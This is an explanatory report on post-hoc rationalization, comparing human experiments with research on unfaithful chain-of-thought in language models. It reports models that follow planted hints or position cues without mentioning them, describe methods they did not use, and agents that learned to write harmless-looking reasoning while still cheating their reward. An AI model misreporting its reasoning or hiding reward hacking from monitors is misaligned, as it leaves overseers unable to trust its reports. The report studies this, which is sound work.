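# Post-hoc rationalization: can stated reasons that misrepresent a decision still improve judgment?

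## What it means for a stated reason to misrepresent a decision

Post-hoc rationalization means defending a choice with reasons that did not produce it. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) recounts that playwrights and satirists noticed it long ago, and that early clinical psychologists, including Freud, emphasized it. Machine-learning researchers have since found a counterpart in language models, which are programs that generate text, including reasons for their own answers. A reason that did not cause a choice may still be a good reason for it, and searching for one may expose a bad choice.

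Suppose a laboratory has money for only one of two experiments. Experiment A retrains an existing model on a smaller, cleaner dataset. Experiment B keeps the data and changes the model's design. The laboratory consults an AI system that learned to make such choices from the results of thousands of earlier projects, and the system picks A. When asked why, it says that errors in the data are limiting accuracy, so cleaning the data will help more than a new design could. Suppose also that this reason, though plausible, played no part in the choice. The system picked A because of a pattern in the past projects, perhaps that proposals which changed one thing at a time tended to do well, and its answer leaves that out.

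Some systems already make such choices. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) set the task of predicting which of two competing ideas for a research goal will score better on standard tests, before anyone runs either. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, assembled 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards and trained a small model that picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict from a short research pitch which of four journal tiers had published the work.

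Research taste is the ability to tell which ideas or experiments will prove worthwhile before anyone carries them out. It is outcome-trained judgment, learned from how past choices turned out rather than from stated principles. For Gong and colleagues, the outcome is what editors accepted, which they treat as a proxy for quality. They regard research taste as tacit knowledge that a field exercises through its editors and reviewers, although none of them can fully explain it. If Gong and colleagues are right, a judge who is asked for reasons may not have them.

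### How such a system learns, and what it writes

A language model produces text one word at a time. Its developers train it on large amounts of text instead of writing its rules by hand. During training, it learns strategies that are spread over the billions of computations it performs for every word. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company does not understand how its Claude models do most of what they do.

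Direct fine-tuning is further training on examples that contain the right answer but no written reasoning. In the experiment by Mule and colleagues, each example has a research goal *g*, two ideas *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub>, and a single digit *y* for the winner. Training adjusts the model to minimize −log P(*y* | *g*, *h*<sub>A</sub>, *h*<sub>B</sub>), which means making the right digit as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include reasons, so if someone then asks the model why it chose A, it has to compose an answer from whatever else it has learned about how researchers argue.

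A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, calculates √(25 + 144) = 13, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Splitting a problem into steps like this often improves the answer.

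In reinforcement learning, a model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and receives a reward if the answer is right. Over many rounds, it produces more of the kinds of text that tend to end in right answers. Mule and colleagues trained a second version of their model this way. In their early attempts with rewards alone, the model earned rewards while leaving its reasoning incomplete, so they first fine-tuned it on sample arguments to teach it what they call a "style" of scientific argumentation. This version reached 71.35%, about six points below the version that wrote no reasons. Neither the fine-tuning nor the reward tests whether the written reasoning led to the answer.

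### Faithful accounts and late ones

The decision process is whatever caused a choice, in a mind or in a model's computation. The stated rationale is the reasons a person or system gives for the choice. A rationale is faithful if it describes the decision process correctly and unfaithful otherwise.

According to Barez and colleagues, a correct description must identify the causes that mattered and relate them to one another properly, but it need not include every computation. Three of their four conditions are that each step is relevant, that the conclusion depends on the steps, and that the account leaves out no critical cause. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would not change the answer. To see how an account can omit a critical cause, suppose someone inserts the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" into the triangle question. A model may copy the figure into its last step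 and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint, so its derivation hides what determined the answer.

Their fourth condition is soundness, meaning that the reasoning meets the normal standards of logic. They call the four conditions jointly necessary, but also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The definition is cleaner without soundness, since a model can truthfully report a bad inference.

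Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. It also differs from correctness, since *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. Faithfulness is much harder to establish than either because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests can give different results for the same kind of model or task.

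A post-hoc rationale is one that the decider composes after the choice is settled, even if no one has announced it yet. Such a rationale can be accurate, though many people take "post-hoc" to mean "false". For example, a referee who rejects a paper because of an arithmetical error on its fourth page might write up her reasons a week later and accurately cite that error. Reasons composed before a choice is settled can also misrepresent it.

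Reasoning can also be post-hoc when it is written before the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied five small language models on four kinds of two-choice question. On most tasks, they could predict a model's answer very well from its internal state just before it began to write its reasoning. They also replaced the finished reasoning with a row of dots, and in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, the answer changed no more than a fifth of the time. In these cases, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. It was also post-hoc by the definition above, because the answer was in effect determined before the reasoning began.

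In the same experiments, however, the written reasoning helped produce the answers to logical deduction puzzles. The early reading predicted these answers much less well, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 65.4% without written reasoning to 89.6% with it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) explains that a model in this situation uses its own text as external memory, looking back at intermediate results and carrying them forward. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls this chain of thought "as computation" and contrasts it with chain of thought "as rationalisation". An account can also be unfaithful when no answer was fixed in advance. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) has a separate category for chains whose steps look coherent but lose their causal connection with the question or the answer.

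### Rationalizing, confabulating and lying

Rationalization is giving reasons that would justify a choice but did not cause it, and presenting them, usually sincerely, as the cause. In an example from Schwitzgebel and Ellis, a newspaper seller giving Dana change mistakes a $20 bill for a $1 bill, and she keeps it. As she walks away, she thinks that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that his papers were wet last week, and that everybody does the same. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen a stranger keep the money.

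Two questions help to diagnose such a case. Would Dana have stayed as confident if these particular justifications had not occurred to her? Would she have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money? Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat the answers as symptoms, not as part of the definition, partly because even a strongly motivated person sometimes gives up a favoured conclusion when she can't find a halfway plausible justification. This matters because it means that asking for reasons could change a choice that reasons did not produce.

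Schwitzgebel and Ellis define rationalization more narrowly than this report does, because they require a distorting factor, such as greed or dislike, to steer the search for reasons. In Experiment A, if the regularity behind the system's pick does predict success, nothing has distorted the choice, so they would not call the system's answer a rationalization. It is one under this report's wider definition because it gives the wrong cause for the pick. An unfaithful rationale therefore does not show that the hidden basis of a choice was bad.

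Psychologists use "confabulation" for a sincere but invented account of one's own choice. The term overlaps with rationalization, but a confabulation need only explain the choice, while a rationalization has to make it look justified. Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, for a model's invention of false premises. When they altered a model's internal state to push it towards the wrong answer on a sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reasoned from that premise. This falsehood is about Messi, although the text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

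Rationalization differs from lying because it is sincere. A liar knows why he acted and says something else. The philosopher Jesse Summers, in a summary of his paper *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, insists that people who rationalize are "not liars" because they believe their explanations, which are much worse than others they could give. These explanations can even be true. For example, a guest who leaves a party early may truthfully say that he is going to see a friend but omit that the friend is his drug dealer. His explanation fails what Barez and colleagues call completeness. Whether a language model can be sincere or lie depends on whether it has beliefs, but judging its rationale doesn't require settling that question, because a rationale is unfaithful whenever it doesn't match the model's computation.

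An honest justification can come after a decision without misrepresenting it. A researcher might say, "I picked A on a hunch. I've since thought it over, and this is the best case I can make for it." She does not claim that this case led her to pick A.

### A report and an argument

People usually expect a rationale to do two separate things, which are to report what caused a choice and to argue that the choice was right. "I chose A because the coin came up heads" may be a completely accurate report, but it gives no grounds for thinking A was the right choice.

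Conversely, a stated reason can be false as a report of how an answer was reached but sound as an argument for it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and Anthropic's summary of the work describes what happens when Claude adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead describes the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15, so you write the 5 and carry the 1. This explanation misreports the computation, but it correctly shows that the sum is 95.

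Some false reports give no support to the answer. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, so this doesn't prove there was no calculation. But if there was none, claiming to have done one doesn't support the answer. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find the intermediate step that its written reasoning described.

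Philosophers of science have long drawn a version of this distinction. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that actual thinking is vague, wanders, and skips steps that a full exposition would need. He proposed that the theory of knowledge should instead study a "logical substitute", a chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He called the way a thinker finds a result the context of discovery, and the form in which the thinker presents it to others the context of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* stresses that the two need not occur at different times. Paul Hoyningen-Huene, whose reading is discussed in *Reichenbach Falls—And Rises?* (2017), sees the useful core of the contrast as the difference between describing and evaluating, which is also the difference between a report and an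 argument.

Reichenbach's own example was the mathematician, and the published proof is still the clearest case. Someone may become convinced of a theorem by a picture, an analogy or a lucky guess, and then spend months on a proof that resembles none of these. The proof is no worse for this, because readers can check each line, and if the lines hold, the theorem holds. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, puts this public checking at the centre of Reichenbach's view that scientists may arrive at their ideas freely, provided that others can test the resulting claims.

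Reichenbach went further and called the reconstruction, in a certain sense, a better way of thinking than the thinking it replaces, because people often understand their own thoughts only once they see them set out. This is a qualified endorsement of rationales written afterwards, since he also required the reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking. A rationale that the system invents for experiment A does not correspond to the thinking behind the decision.

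The comparison with proof also holds only in part. A sound argument needs true premises as well as a conclusion that follows from them. The proof's premises are axioms and established results, whereas the case for A rests on a claim about the world, that errors in the data are what limits accuracy. A reader who sees that the inference is valid may still be unable to check that claim without running the experiment, and an argument's soundness helps readers less when they can check less of it.

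### Whose judgment might improve

"Can unfaithful reasons improve judgment?" has no single answer until one says whose judgment is in question. There are three candidates.

1. The decider's present choice. The system has to make a case for A, no case holds up, and it switches to B. A justification test turns this into a rule: a choice stands only if the decider can give an acceptable rationale for it.
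2. The decider's later choices. The laboratory runs A, and the stated reason sticks. Next month the system looks for errors in the data first. Summers counts something like this among the benefits of rationalization, because to offer a reason for one act is to endorse it for others. Whether the later choices get better depends on whether the reason was any good.
3. An audience's assessment. The head of the laboratory reads the rationale and decides how far to trust the pick. She may spot a flaw or see a merit that she had missed. She may also come away with nothing except more confidence. Persuasive cover is a rise in an audience's trust that a rationale causes without making the decision any more likely to be right.

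A rationale can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. For example, it may leave the choice of A unchanged, give the system a useful rule for next time, and mislead the head of the laboratory about both the choice and the rule. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists similar uses for explanations, including improving future decisions, checking, teaching, assigning blame and persuading.

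Different audiences also need different things from a rationale. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes for the model's real reasoning. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. If the judge wants to know whether the model relied on something the law forbids, she can't learn that from an argument for the prediction, however good. The head of the laboratory mainly wants to know whether experiment A will work, and for that a sound argument is enough, even if it misreports the system's reasoning. She needs an accurate report of that reasoning when she has to decide how far to trust the system's next pick.

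## Evidence that stated reasons often are not the causes

To show that someone gave the wrong reason for a choice, a researcher has to know the right one, and usually nobody does. Experimenters therefore introduce a cause themselves. They vary some influence, such as the order of goods on a table, and see whether people's choices change with it. If the choices change, the experimenters know one thing that affected them and can check whether people mention it when asked for their reasons. The method also works on language models, and researchers can also examine a model's internal state before it has written any reasons.

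### People who name the wrong cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported the best-known experiments of this kind. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In a similar study with four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to favor the right-hand end.

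In another experiment, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs and then answered some apparently unrelated questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports didn't match the pairs' actual effects. For some words nobody credited the pair, while for others far more students credited it than it could have influenced.

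Some of the students' explanations may have been right. Since 10% gave the expected word without a cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would presumably have done so anyway, and some of them may well have thought of Tide because of their mothers. Nisbett and Wilson concede that other causes may often have mattered more than the ones they planted. In such cases the explanation is incomplete rather than false.

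An older experiment they retell is harder to excuse in this way. In 1931, the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

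People can also get cause and effect backwards. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm in one and rigid and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were essentially the same in both. They then said that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they judged his accent.

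Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own responses by consulting ordinary theories about what causes what. In a study they cite as support, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* about a drunken mother whose baby drowns. Some students got a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that students reported, yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same effects. Since people can give similar answers without reading the description, those who did read it may not be relying on their memory of the experience either.

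On this account, people report the true cause of a decision accurately when it is noticeable and common sense would suggest it. Their accuracy therefore depends more on the situation than on any ability to look inward. A judge who has learned to respond to a pattern that nobody in the field talks about would be especially unlikely to report it.

### How strong the human evidence is

We can't infer from these experiments how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected mistaken reports. They add that they were bad at predicting which influences would work, so the selection may have mattered less than they intended. They questioned people seconds or minutes after the event, and accept that interrupting people mid-thought or coaching them to attend to their own thinking might produce better reports.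 They conclude that whatever access people have to their own thinking is not enough for accurate answers to the questions that experimenters, friends and employers normally ask.

The psychologist Tom Stafford goes further in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* (Stafford, 2020). He argues for another explanation of the stockings study: the shoppers faced an impossible question, since the stockings were identical, and it may be reasonable to give an implausible answer to a psychologist who asks one. Failing to mention a reason also doesn't prove that a person has no access to it. Nisbett and Wilson themselves allow that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. These objections make the most famous experiment look rather weak. They have less force against Maier's experiment, because he asked people how they had found the solution,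 which was an ordinary question with a true answer.

Stafford also complains that psychologists describe small effects as gross errors. In a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance (the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict), participants' ratings of how much they enjoyed a task moved by 1.40 points on an 11-point scale, or about 13%. He calculates a shift of about 11% in another early study and only about 1% in a 2010 study that other psychologists had used as a key illustration of rationalization. These figures are a good reason to doubt that people routinely change their beliefs to fit what they have done. They are less relevant to how often people misidentify causes, because someone can mistake the cause of a small shift as easily as that of a large one.

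Stafford makes a similar point about split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains, and psychologists often cite them as evidence that the mind invents explanations for actions it did not initiate. Stafford accepts that such cases suggest what people are capable of, but denies that they show how ordinary people usually think. He claims that the evidence for rationalization is much weaker than most people suppose, not that rationalization is unreal.

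### Reasons that shift before the verdict

The people in these experiments explained their choices after making them. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) asked whether people's views of the reasons change while they are still deciding.

The researchers first asked 50 students for their opinions on a series of unconnected situations, on a scale from −5 to 5. The students then read about a lawsuit that raised the same issues. Quest, a software company, was suing an investor called Smith for posting a gloomy message about it online. After the message appeared, Quest's share price fell and it went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether Smith was vindictive, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. The researchers told the students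 to play the judge, but to wait to decide until another judge had ruled on a similar case. While they waited, the students rated the arguments again. The researchers then announced that no ruling was coming, asked for a verdict and took a final set of ratings.

Simon and colleagues measured the change by calculating how strongly each student agreed with Quest's position overall. Before they had heard of the case, students who would later find for Quest scored 0.80 points higher than those who would find for Smith. The gap was 2.23 by the second rating and 2.55 after the verdict, so about four-fifths of the increase came before anyone gave a verdict. Having to state a preliminary leaning before rating the arguments made no difference.

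The six opinions also became correlated. The researchers measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when the answers to a set of questions are unrelated and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together. It rose from −0.25 before the case to 0.74 during the delay. A student who thought the message unfounded now also tended to think the internet resembled a newspaper, although the two questions have little bearing on each other.

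Students made the same shift when they hadn't been told they would have to decide. In a second experiment, 125 students read the case believing they would have to memorize it, and the gap grew from 0.77 to 2.18. In a third, with 166 students, the gap grew just as much among those who expected to explain the arguments to someone else, or to hear more about them later, as among those playing the judge. Making sense of conflicting material seems to be enough to push people's assessments towards one side.

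The students who reached opposite verdicts had read the same case, so the case alone cannot explain why their ratings moved apart. But the experiments don't show that the arguments had no effect. Simon and colleagues think that the arguments support an emerging verdict, and that the emerging verdict in turn strengthens the arguments that favour it. On this view, a student who says she found for Quest because the message was unfounded and malicious is partly right, but she leaves out that these points came to look stronger as she leaned towards Quest.

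She may not be able to supply the missing part. Simon and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people had difficulty recalling the ratings they had given before they decided. Nisbett and Wilson describe a more dramatic case, in which researchers planted a persuasive opponent in high-school students' discussions of busing to integrate schools. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it. When the researchers asked for their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers, these students, on average, recalled having been against it all along.

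The lawsuit experiments used a single case, which was so evenly balanced that the verdicts split almost in half. The shift might be smaller where the evidence clearly favours one side. Despite the balance, over 90% of the students in the first experiment had at least moderate confidence in their verdicts. If asked for reasons, they would have described a much more one-sided case than the one they had read.

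### Hidden influences on language models

Researchers have repeated the basic experiment on language models. In a 2023 study described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the options in a set of multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning supported whichever answer they gave and never mentioned position. This is much like the stockings study, except that the questions had right answers and the hidden influence led the models away from them.

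In the same year, Lanham and colleagues deleted or corrupted steps in a model's chain of thought, rather than altering the question, and checked whether its answer changed. If a model still gives 12 as the answer to √144 after the researchers remove the step "144 = 12 × 12", that step apparently had little effect on the answer.

Both studies used models that are now old. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. When they added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question, the models usually gave the hinted answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Cox and colleagues, summarizing the same work, give a lower figure of under 20%. Another study cited by Barez and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59%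 of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training. This kind of training may therefore make chains of thought disclose more of what influenced the answer, but the figure for DeepSeek-R1 varies a good deal from test to test.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions, which addresses the objection that planted hints are artificial. They asked models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and found that models leaned systematically towards yes or towards no, then justified their answers. If a model answers yes to both questions, at least one of its arguments supports a falsehood, and the leaning towards yes appears in neither argument. They also found models silently correcting their own errors. A model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the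 next line.

### An answer that is readable before the reasoning

All these tests infer what happened inside a model from its inputs and outputs. Cox and colleagues looked inside the model, which is how they could predict many answers before the reasoning began. They also wanted to know whether the model's internal representation of the answer had any influence, and what the model would write if they changed it. They used four kinds of question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement about sports is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion follows from a few facts about order, such as which of three books is leftmost.

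A model's internal state at any point in a text is a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded this list, *x*, at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. They did so for 500 questions, let the model finish each one, and sorted the recordings by its final answer. Averaging the two groups gave μ<sub>yes</sub> and μ<sub>no</sub>, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction:

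*w* = μ<sub>yes</sub> − μ<sub>no</sub>

For each new question, they calculated how closely *x* pointed along *w* and used the result to predict the model's answer, a method called a linear probe. They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen one it will answer "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

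The probe was almost perfect for all five models on the anachronism and social questions. On sports, it scored above 0.9 for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for which it scored 0.808. On logical deduction, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

A reading can predict an answer without helping to cause it, as a barometer predicts rain. To test for influence, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its internal state towards the opposite answer while it wrote. At each step they replaced *x* with *x* + α*w*, where α sets the strength and direction of the push. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to *w*. Pushing along *w* flipped more answers in every case. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected much less.

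Another model, GPT-5-mini, then examined the reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers. Sometimes the pushed model invented a premise and argued validly from it. One puzzle stated that the golfer Mel finished above Ada. The model reversed their order and concluded that Ada came first. At other times it stated the facts correctly and then drew a conclusion they did not support. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected that same statement as implausible in the next sentence. In a random sample of 200 chains of reasoning, GPT-5-mini found invented premises with a valid conclusion in 47, true premises with an unsupported conclusion in 40, and both faults in 108. On a second pass it gave the same label 81.5% of the time, so these counts are approximate.

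The invented premises are the closest thing in this research to human rationalization, since the model produces the false claims required to support its conclusion. But the researchers applied the push throughout the response, including at the words of the final answer. Some answers may have flipped because the push acted directly on those words, rather than because the model had begun with a different answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

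### Where written reasoning changes the answer

If a model has already settled on an answer, writing out reasons should not make it more accurate. Cox and colleagues also measured accuracy with and without written reasoning, and their results partly support this. The averages below are across the five models.

| Kind of question | AUC of the probe before reasoning | Average change in accuracy with reasoning (points) | Range across models (points) |
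|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 | −1.4 to +2.6 |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | +1.2 | −10.4 to +11.8 |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | +9.4 | +7.4 to +11.2 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | +9.7 | −0.2 to +24.2 |

Reasoning brought the largest average gain on logical deduction, where the probe was weakest. Gemma 2 9B's 24.2-point improvement, described earlier, was on this task. Reasoning did not help on social questions, where the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly in advance. On anachronisms, it lowered Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score from 77.6% to 67.2%.

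The pattern is much less consistent within each kind of question. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning even though its early answers were the easiest for the probe to predict, while Gemma 2 2B had the least predictable early answers and gained nothing. Reasoning can help a model that hasn't settled on an answer, but only if the model reasons well enough. Qwen 2.5 7B gained 11.8 points on anachronisms, although the probe could already predict its answers perfectly. The likely reason is that the two conditions also used different prompts. When Cox and colleagues asked for an answer alone, they removed the reasoning from the worked examples, so part of the gain may have come from reading those examples. When they replaced the model's own reasoning with dots but left the worked examples intact, only 6% of its answers changed.

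An answer that a probe can read early may still change. The probe scored 0.956 for Gemma 2 9B on sports, yet replacing the model's reasoning with dots changed 52% of its answers. Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a similar passage that supported the wrong answer. On anachronisms, dots changed at most 14% of any model's answers, so the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to reach them, but the misleading passage changed between 52% and 78%.

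Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied when an early answer gives way. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. They split the process into two stages. If *Q* is the question, *R* the written reasoning and *A* the answer, then

P(*A*, *R* | *Q*) = P(*R* | *Q*) × P(*A* | *Q*, *R*)

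The first factor covers writing the reasoning, and the second covers answering based on it. An early belief could distort either step. Wan and colleagues estimated this belief from the probabilities a model gives each option when it must answer immediately. They counted the belief as strong when one option had most of the probability.

They did their most detailed analysis on Mistral-7B, a small model, answering common-sense questions. When its initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, said less about why the other options were wrong, and was more likely to support its original choice. When its initial answer was confidently wrong, it tended to stay wrong. The stronger these mistaken beliefs were, the more of the errors arose when the model wrote its reasoning. Its final answers generally followed from that reasoning, but the reasoning already favoured the wrong answer. A test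 that checks only whether the answer follows from the text would miss this bias.

Holding on to a confident answer is a bias only when the confidence is misplaced. Wan and colleagues also rely on correlations and on an indirect measure of belief. Still, their accuracy figures for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) resemble those of Cox and colleagues. Written reasoning raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra problems from 24.4% to 52.8%, but lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 71.1% to 69.0%.

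Both studies used models far smaller than today's commercial ones. Cox and colleagues repeated their work on only one model trained to reason at length, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. There the probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and pushing along *w* changed hardly any answers. They suspect that such models work out more of their answers while writing, though they acknowledge that their way of pushing may be too weak. They also argue that efficiency favors post-hoc reasoning in these models, since reworking an answer wastes effort when the first guess is already reliable.

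### Is the unfaithfulness overstated?

Under some of the tests, sensible behaviour counts as a fault. Cox and colleagues describe a model that is given an easy question and reasoning that contains a planted mistake. The model can give the answer it would have reached anyway, or the wrong answer that the reasoning implies. Most users would prefer the right answer, but a model that gives it counts as unfaithful because it has departed from its written reasoning.

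Deleting a step can also mislead researchers. Barez and colleagues explain that a model often has several routes to an answer, and if a researcher blocks one, another can take over. The deleted step in the square-root example may therefore have contributed to the original answer, even if the answer stayed the same without it. Edited reasoning may also be so unlike what the model would write for itself that the model's response to it reveals little about how the model normally works.

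Zaman and Srivastava warn that counting how often models mention hints can exaggerate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite this warning and reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to rely on a medical system, but it doesn't settle how common unfaithful reasoning is.

Another argument is that on hard enough tasks the written reasoning must be among the causes of the answer, because the model needs the intermediate results it writes down. Barez and colleagues accept that this happens, and cite evidence that reading AI agents' chains of thought can expose cheating, where an agent earns its reward by a trick instead of doing the task. But in that research, when the developers also rewarded agents for chains of thought that looked harmless, the agents learned to write such reasoning and kept cheating. Barez and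 colleagues therefore want researchers to test faithfulness task by task.

They also distinguish kinds of unfaithful reasoning by what a reader can still learn from them. If a model follows a hint but defends the answer on other grounds, they call its reasoning "actively misleading", because it describes a process that did not determine the answer. If a model silently corrects an error, the answer may be right although the steps are wrong, and a careful reader can discover this from the text alone. If a model uses a shortcut that it doesn't mention, they regard the reasoning as incomplete but not false, and as useful once someone has validated it. This last kind can be detected only by examining the model's internals. Their verdict on it seems generous when applied to Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, which described carrying the 1 when the model had done something else.

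Barez and colleagues also consider a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases but gives the doctor an explanation from textbook medicine. The explanation may help her check the diagnosis. It may also hide a systematic error in how the model reaches its answers and lead her to trust the model too much.

*FaithCoT-Bench* gives a rough estimate of how often reasoning is unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint or altered a model's state. Two experts labelled 1,183 chains of thought by four models, on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology, and judged 389 of them, about a third, unfaithful. The share was 23% where the answer was correct and 52% where it was wrong. The experts could see only the text, so they looked for signs such as skipped steps and selective explanations. They may have missed fluent reasoning that had no connection with the answer, and labelled some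 reasoning unfaithful only because it was clumsy. Skipped steps can also cause wrong answers, which may explain some of the difference between the two shares.

The experiments show that both people and models can give sincere-sounding reasons that omit, invert or invent the causes of a choice, in ordinary tasks as well as contrived ones. Such reasons are common, but the experiments don't establish a single rate for people or for models. They also show that some stated reasons are real causes, as when a model has to work through a logic puzzle in writing to solve it. A reader usually cannot tell from the wording alone whether a stated reason was a real cause.

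## How a false account of a decision could still catch an error

Suppose the head of the laboratory refuses to fund any experiment unless the system can make an acceptable case for it. Suppose also that the system's cases are always unfaithful. Her rule is a justification test, and it could still improve the system's choices, by an argument with three premises:

1. People can check a rationale as an argument, whatever caused the choice.
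2. Good rationales are easier to find for right choices than for wrong ones.
3. When the search for a good rationale fails, the decider reconsiders.

If all this is true, requiring reasons should raise accuracy, because the test stops wrong choices more often than right ones and a second attempt corrects some of the wrong ones.

### Checking an argument without knowing where it came from

This works best in mathematics. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes using a language model to check solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The model proposes specific errors in a solution, then judges 16 times whether each one is substantial. The procedure doesn't depend on how the solver found the solution. It rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and only 2 of 50 valid ones.

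How the model checked solutions mattered a great deal. When it voted 16 times on each solution as a whole, with the same 5% target for wrongly rejecting valid work, it rejected nothing. The model had voted all 16 times against at least two of the 100 valid solutions used to set the threshold, so even a unanimous vote was not enough to reject a solution.

Checks outside mathematics usually cover less. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that testing code on sample inputs is less comprehensive than using a proof checker, and that such tests can pass wrong code or fail correct code. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI models in economic theory, warns that a checker who fails to break a claim has not certified it. If the proposer and the checker believe the same false lemma, the checker will miss the error. Likewise, if the head of the laboratory shares the system's mistaken belief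 about what limits accuracy, she will approve its case for A.

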